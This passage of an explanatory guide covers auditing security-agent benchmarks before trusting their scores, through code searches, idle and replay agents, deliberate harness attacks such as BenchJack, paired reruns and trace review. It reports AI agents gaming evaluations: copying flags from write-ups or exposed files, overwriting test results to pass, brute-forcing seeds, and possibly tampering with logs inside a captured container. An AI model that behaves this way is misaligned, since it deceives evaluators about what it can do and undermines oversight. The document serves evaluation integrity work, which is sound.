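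Wan therefore counts VAST's 1,387 instances separately from the 81 combinations of a flaw, the software that runs it and a business setting that they come from, and from the 72 families of flaws. Eleven of these families share one pattern, in which the attacker finds a leaked key and uses it to sign a forged request, so counting them as one leaves 62 families. For a claim about web vulnerabilities in general, 62 is a much better guide to the amount of independent evidence than 1,387.

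Automatic checks can also miss targets that don't contain the flaw they are supposed to have. Every VAST instance had to pass four checks:

1. Ordinary use of the application works.
2. The reference attack succeeds.
3. Incomplete attacks fail.
4. The reference attack fails once the tester switches on a fix, while ordinary use still works.

An earlier version of VAST had 88 combinations and 1,597 instances, all of which had passed. Wan then read the code for 12 of the combinations line by line and withdrew seven. One was supposed to let the attacker run commands as administrator, but the program only compared some text and returned a success message. Another was supposed to involve Kerberos, a system for logging in to networks, but only looked up a ticket in a list.

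Such a target could pass all four checks without anyone breaking into anything. Suppose the shop returns a success message whenever a request contains a particular phrase. The reference attack includes the phrase, so it succeeds. An incomplete attack leaves the phrase out and fails, and the "fix" turns off the comparison.

The seven withdrawn combinations are 8% of the original 88 but more than half of the 12 that Wan read by hand. Wan kept the other five only after narrowing their descriptions. An automated scan checked the remaining 76, but it looks for the expected software calls in the code and can't prove that an attack reaches them. The 12 were added later and claimed more complicated set-ups, so the older combinations may well be sounder, but someone would have to read them to confirm it.

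VAST also changes surface identifiers whenever a tester resets a target. Wan hasn't measured whether this affects scores and doesn't claim that it stops agents from using memorised solutions.

### How to compare agents on changing targets

Agents should be tested on the same seeds so that none scores higher because it drew easier variants. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 variants once, and the variance is 0.09 between targets and 0.16 between runs, as in the earlier example. With separate variants, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × (0.09 + 0.16)/50 = 0.01, so the standard error is 0.10. With shared variants that are equally hard for both agents, the 0.09 cancels out and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.16/50) = 0.08. Matching that precision with separate variants would take about 78 variants per agent.

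The tester should draw the seeds after the developers have finished their agents, and publish the seeds only after the test. Developers who know a seed in advance can tune their agents to the target it produces, just as they can with a hardcoded target. Publishing the seeds lets other researchers rerun the same variants, but a test of a later agent should include new variants.

Unsolvable variants lower agents' scores. If one variant in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds on 60% of the others will score 54%, and a perfect agent will score 90%. The tester can remove these variants by running a reference solution on each one and rejecting those it fails to solve. The tester should also report how many variants were rejected and why, since some may be solvable but too difficult for the reference method.

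Scores on new variants aren't comparable with older scores on the original tasks. If an earlier agent passed 70% of the originals and a new one passes 60% of the variants, the new agent could be worse, or the variants could be harder. Running the new agent on both versions gives one score to compare with the older result and another that is less affected by memorisation and tuning. A report could state, for example, that the agent passed 85% of 40 original tasks and 60% of 200 variants, five per task, and list what the generator changed.

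## How can a harness be audited before its scores are trusted?

New flags and addresses don't help if the harness leaks its answers or the grader checks the wrong thing, so testers should audit the harness before they rely on its scores. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work and computing power. Testers can search the code without running any tests, and they can run agents that do nothing or replay old answers without a language model. The later steps require full test runs and a lot of reading.

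| Step | Result that would show a fault |
|---|---|
| Search the agent, harness and target code for fixed addresses, ports and secrets | The agent's code contains a target's address or flag, or the agent can open a file that holds the expected flag |
| Run an agent that does nothing and one that replays stored answers | Either agent passes a task |
| Change one fixed value at a time and rerun the same tasks | The agent loses many more tasks than it gains, although the reference solution still works |
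| Read the traces of passes | The flag appears before any attack that could have revealed it |

### Search the code

Three text searches find the most obvious values:

```
grep -rnE  '([0-9]{1,3}\.){3}[0-9]{1,3}'    agent/ harness/ target/
grep -rniE 'port\W+[0-9]+'                  agent/ harness/ target/
grep -rniE 'flag\{|htb\{|password|secret'   agent/ harness/ target/
```

The first looks for anything formatted like a network address, the second for port numbers, and the third for flags and other secrets. In the invented shop's task record, they would find the addresses 172.20.0.5 and 172.20.0.9, port 8080 and the flag FLAG{copper-lantern-41}.

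The tester then has to decide which results are faults. A target's address in the agent's prompts, tools or saved notes is nearly always a fault, because the agent should get the address from the task. The harness has to store the expected flag somewhere, so the tester checks whether the agent can open that file and whether the flag changes between runs. A fixed value in the target may be the vulnerability itself, like the guessable password in the AutoPenBench example.

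The search should include earlier versions of the files, since a deleted answer can survive in a project's Git history. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) removed this history from *VEX-BENCH*, which tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a software component affects a larger project. They also kept the answers outside the agent's container.

A text search misses values that are encoded or assembled at runtime. It also can't find a habit an agent learned in training, so the address-dependent agent in NetSecGame could have passed this step.

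A language model can read the files more thoroughly. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used one to check 34,285 tasks from 168 general benchmarks. The model flagged major faults, such as contradictory instructions or a wrong answer key, in 25.7% of them. It found more faults when it also had records of agents' attempts. Even then, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, it fully identified only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores on that set by 9.6%, so undetected faults can lower scores as well as raise them.

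### Run agents that should fail

The idle agent does nothing and submits an empty answer. If it passes, either the grader's condition was true before any attack, or the harness treats a missing result as a success.

The tester should also submit malformed answers, to see what happens when the grader crashes. CVE-Bench recorded some crashes as failures. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite fault in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests. When MLE-bench's scoring code crashes, it returns an empty score, and the rest of the program doesn't treat that as a failure.

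The replay agent submits flags saved from earlier runs or copied from write-ups. If it passes a task, that task's flag hasn't changed. A loose grader makes replaying easier. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes Cybench runs graded by case-insensitive substring match. If such a grader looks for the flag anywhere in the submission, an agent could submit all the published flags in one string and pass every task without knowing which task it was on.

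A second replay agent can repeat the commands from a stored attack and submit whatever flag they return. If it passes a test of skill, another agent could pass the same test by remembering the attack.

The tester also needs to run the reference solution, which should pass, from the agent's own container with the same network access. This shows whether the agent can reach and attack the target. *CyberEvolver* left out 8 of the 200 tasks in the NYU set because they didn't start.

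A broken target can also cause false passes. In tests by Milner and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target of a Cybench web task, because the host name didn't resolve and there was no such service on the local network. It then found the flag in the organisers' online write-up, and the run counted as a pass.

### Attack the harness on purpose

These simple agents find only the faults that take little effort to exploit. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose treating a security benchmark as a system under attack, because breaking it would take the same skill it measures. If the official target is a well-tested cryptographic library, escaping from an ordinary container may be easier than finding a flaw in the library.

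They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on "inner protections", such as training that discourages a model from cheating, rather than "outer protections", such as strong isolation and separate privileges for the agent and the answers. A tester can check the outer protections by telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget, for example $10,000. If the agent can't break the harness within that budget, and other agents solve the tasks for less, a high score is more likely to reflect skill.

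They acknowledge that this is no guarantee. The result also depends on the cheating agent. A newer model might break the same harness for much less, so testers should repeat the exercise with each new generation of models. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend recording commands, file access and network traffic from outside the agent's environment. An agent that has taken over its container could alter a log kept inside it.

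BenchJack, the program that Wang, Li and colleagues built, automates such attacks. It guides a coding agent, Claude Code, through three stages:

1. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks.
2. It looks for eight classes of flaw, such as answers shipped with the test, weak text matching, or a grader that shares the tested agent's environment.
3. It writes an exploit and revises it to get the highest possible score without solving the tasks.

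The coding agent can study the whole benchmark, but the finished exploit may use only information and actions available to an agent taking the test.

Wang, Li and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks of general agents, none of which tests hacking. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. Nine of the exploits passed nearly every task. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, the exploit was a nine-line file that the testing program loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. These results measure how easily an agent could cheat, and ordinary agents may cheat much less often.

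The researchers then had a second agent repair each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked again. The repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Many of the others had deeper design problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, so BenchJack found new exploits. After three rounds of repair, fewer than 10% of tasks on the four better-designed benchmarks were still exploitable. BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

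A tester therefore needs to try a new attack after a repair, because the old exploit's failure doesn't prove that the repair worked. The tester should also rerun the reference solutions, since a grader that rejected every answer would block every exploit too.

### Change one value and rerun

Suppose an agent passes 30 of 40 tasks. The tester changes the addresses and flags and reruns the same 40 tasks, and this time the agent passes 18. The results for each task are as follows.

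| | Passes after the change | Fails after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed originally | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Failed originally | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Like McNemar's test, the exact sign test uses only the tasks with different results, of which there are 16 here. If the change had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The chance of two or fewer gains in 16 tosses is

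(1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 0.0021

Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. The pass rate fell by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 47, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

The test has to be paired because the two totals don't show how many tasks changed. A fall from 30 passes to 18 could come from 12 losses and no gains, which gives p = 0.0005, or from 22 losses and 10 gains, which gives p = 0.05. A test for two separate samples would treat the results as coming from 80 unrelated tasks and give the same p-value in both cases.

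### What else could cause the drop?

The sign test can't identify the cause. The most important alternative to a shortcut is that the change broke some targets. For example, the shop's program may still look for its database at the old address. To check this, the tester runs the reference solution on all 40 changed targets. If it fails on nine of the 14 lost tasks and works everywhere else, the tester must exclude those nine from the comparison. That leaves five losses and two gains (p = 0.45), which is hardly any evidence of a shortcut.

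The grader can also mishandle the new values, as when a picoCTF grader cut the final letter from some flags. Something unrelated may have changed too, such as the model version or the load on its servers. The tester can rule out many such causes by running the original and changed tasks in mixed order over the same period.

Reruns need to include the tasks that the agent failed. If the tester reruns only the 30 passes, the number of passes can fall but not rise, so even an agent that takes no shortcuts will seem to get worse.

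The sign test also assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten of the 14 lost tasks use the same container template, one fault in that template could explain all ten.

The example also changes two values at once, so the tester can't tell which one matters. To separate them, the tester could run one version with only new addresses and another with only new flags. If the agent passes 29 tasks with new flags and 19 with new addresses, the addresses are probably responsible. If it passes about 30 in both versions, the problem appears only when both values change together, and the tester should look for a fault in how the harness combines the changes.

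A steady pass rate doesn't rule out a remembered or published attack, so the tester also has to read the traces.

### Read the traces of passes

Milner and colleagues built a program called CTF-ABACUS to audit traces on a large scale. They ran D-CIPHER with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a small set called CTFTiny and a set from the training site Hack The Box. There were 1,435 attempts. After excluding 47 runs they couldn't evaluate, they had 1,056 in which the agent recovered a flag.

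D-CIPHER has a planner that delegates work to other agents, so CTF-ABACUS first puts all their actions in chronological order. A language model labels each action with a penetration-testing phase and a technique, and identifies the first action that actually exploits the target. CTF-ABACUS then finds where the flag first appears. If the flag came from the target after that action, CTF-ABACUS counts the pass as backed by observed exploitation. People reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning.

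| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| Observed exploitation of the target | 72.9% |
| Working it out in its reasoning | 10.9% |
| Finding it exposed, without a demonstrated attack | 14.3% |
| Remembering it or looking it up | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 0.3% |

Observed exploitation backed between 62% and 87% of recovered flags, depending on the test set, with the lowest share on Cybench.

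The 10.9% of flags that agents worked out in their reasoning can be legitimate. All six models worked out the flag this way on the rev-76 task, while all six found it exposed on robust_cbc. A rule that requires observed exploitation fails all 12 runs, although only the robust_cbc runs skipped the work. Counting the worked-out flags as supported raises the supported share from 72.9% to 83.8%.

Requiring observed exploitation lowered the models' scores by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. (The paper gives these as plain percentages, but its totals imply an average relative fall of 27%, which is outside that range.) It also changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box tasks, where the old ranking did not predict the new one.

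These changes are weak evidence that some models rely on shortcuts more than others. The models lost similar amounts, and differences between models explained no more of the variation in the correction than chance would. Small random differences are enough to reorder models with similar scores. The correction varied between test sets by much more than chance could explain, so it mainly reflects the tasks.

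Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a keyword detector that used the command that first revealed the flag to classify whether a pass was backed by exploitation. It flagged 29.0% of the passes that were not backed by exploitation, but also 28.2% of those that were. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28. The detector was almost useless because the same command can appear in both kinds of pass. For instance, listing the readable text in a program is a normal way to analyse it, but it may also reveal a flag that someone left there by mistake.

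Keyword searches are still useful for deciding what to read, as in the audit by Kouremetis and colleagues.

To check CTF-ABACUS, security researchers judged a sample of 92 passes without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of genuine exploitation and 86.7% of its verdicts that no exploitation had been demonstrated. The second figure is less certain because the percentages imply that it covers only 15 or 30 cases. If the researchers were right in every disagreement and the sample is typical, the share of passes backed by exploitation would fall from 73% to about 70%.

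### Did the shortcut affect the score?

A suspicious action in a trace doesn't necessarily mean the score is wrong. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) check whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a file containing the flag but never submits the flag, it has found a leak that the tester should fix, but the leak hasn't raised its score.

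Inflation here is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In five cases from general agent tests, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases were selected and had a suitable comparison, so they show how large the effect can be but not its typical size.

In one of their constructed tests, an agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found one that reproduced the first random value it had seen, and could then predict the best choice in every round. If a hacking harness generates flags from a short or visible seed, an agent could calculate the flag in the same way, so the audit should check that the agent can't see or guess the seed.

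A trace can also show a real attack on the wrong flaw. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks, the agent gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. To pass, as in *CyberBinGym*, the input has to crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined one complete run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%). They judged, mostly with the help of a language model, that 89 of the passing inputs triggered a different flaw, and that there was too little evidence to decide on another ten. Counting these 99 as failures lowers the pass rate to 78.8%.

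In one of these tasks, using the text-layout library HarfBuzz, the agent triggered a flaw in a different part of the program from the intended one. The repaired version happened to fix that flaw too, so the grader accepted the input. Comparing two versions reliably identifies the triggered flaw only if the intended repair is the sole difference between them.

Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 205 of these, the repaired version still contained a flaw that matched the description. An agent that found this flaw could crash both versions and be marked as failing, even though it had done what the description asked. The audit should therefore include some failed attempts. Language models also did much of this classification, and Ding and Wu say the models' verdicts on individual inputs need independent checks.

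### Does a stricter harness lower honest scores?

Testers may worry that strict controls will also stop agents from solving tasks legitimately. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared ordinary and hardened versions of the same environment by running 13 models on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. The ordinary version followed common practice, leaving some grading files in folders the agent could read.

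In one task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the finished list and copied it in two steps. When Thaman removed that file, the same agent solved the task without the shortcut.

Thaman tried four protections separately and then together. An exploit here means any of six kinds of shortcut or interference with the test.

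| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Random file names or markers in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to unnecessary files | 4.1% |
| Separate grader with strict input checks and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four protections | 0.8% |

The success rate was 83.2% in the ordinary environment and 82.8% in the fully hardened one, a difference well within what chance could produce. Strict controls therefore did little to hinder legitimate solutions. The result also suggests that exploits had barely inflated the success rate, because the grader recomputed the answers and agents could usually solve the tasks without a shortcut.

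Of the four protections, separating and protecting the grader had the largest effect and randomisation had the smallest. The tasks didn't involve hacking and the sandbox had no internet access, so the order could differ for hacking agents. Still, the result supports fixing leaks and isolating the grader before spending much effort on new variants.

The exploit rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Thaman checked the automatic classifier by hand on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. Finding none in 50 is still compatible with almost 6% of unflagged runs containing one, so the true exploit rate in the hardened environment could be several times 0.8%.

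All 13 models also used exploits more often on harder tasks, although the available shortcuts were the same. The rate for o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. An audit on easy tasks may therefore miss exploits that appear on harder ones. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents or harness change.

### What a published score should state

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes reporting guidelines for tests whose faults can't all be fixed, as ddkang notes in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. For hacking agents, reporting six items would let readers judge how far a score applies beyond one environment. The example below is invented.

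| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Distinct targets | 40 original tasks from four contests, with five variants of each and one run per variant |
| What varied between runs | Flags, addresses and ports changed; vulnerabilities and network layout did not |
| Network access | Software downloads only; the tester confirmed that other sites were blocked |
| Traces checked | All 120 passes and 20 of the 80 failures |
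| Clean solve rate | 104 of 200 (52%), with a pass rate of 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Held-out targets | 9 of 20 passed (45%), on tasks written after the developers had finished the agent |

The first item keeps readers from mistaking 200 runs for 200 independent tasks. The second shows which shortcuts the test could have blocked.

The entry on network access should describe the agent's tools as well as the connection, since a search engine makes write-ups much easier to find. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that the agents in its Cybench runs had only a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers. It also reports that they could make up to three submissions per task and that each score is the average of three runs.

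The share of traces checked matters because a small sample can easily miss shortcuts. If a tester reads 30 randomly chosen passes and finds no shortcuts, almost 10% of all passes could still have used them. The report should also say who or what read the traces, and how often people agreed with an automated judge.

Testers should report the clean solve rate next to the pass rate and state their rule for what counts as a shortcut. Readers can then see, for example, whether the tester rejected flags that an agent had worked out in its reasoning.

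Live contests like those Lee and colleagues used are one source of held-out targets. The report should give the number of held-out tasks as well as the percentage passed. This agent passed 9 of 20 (45%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%, so the result is compatible with no drop from its clean solve rate of 52%.
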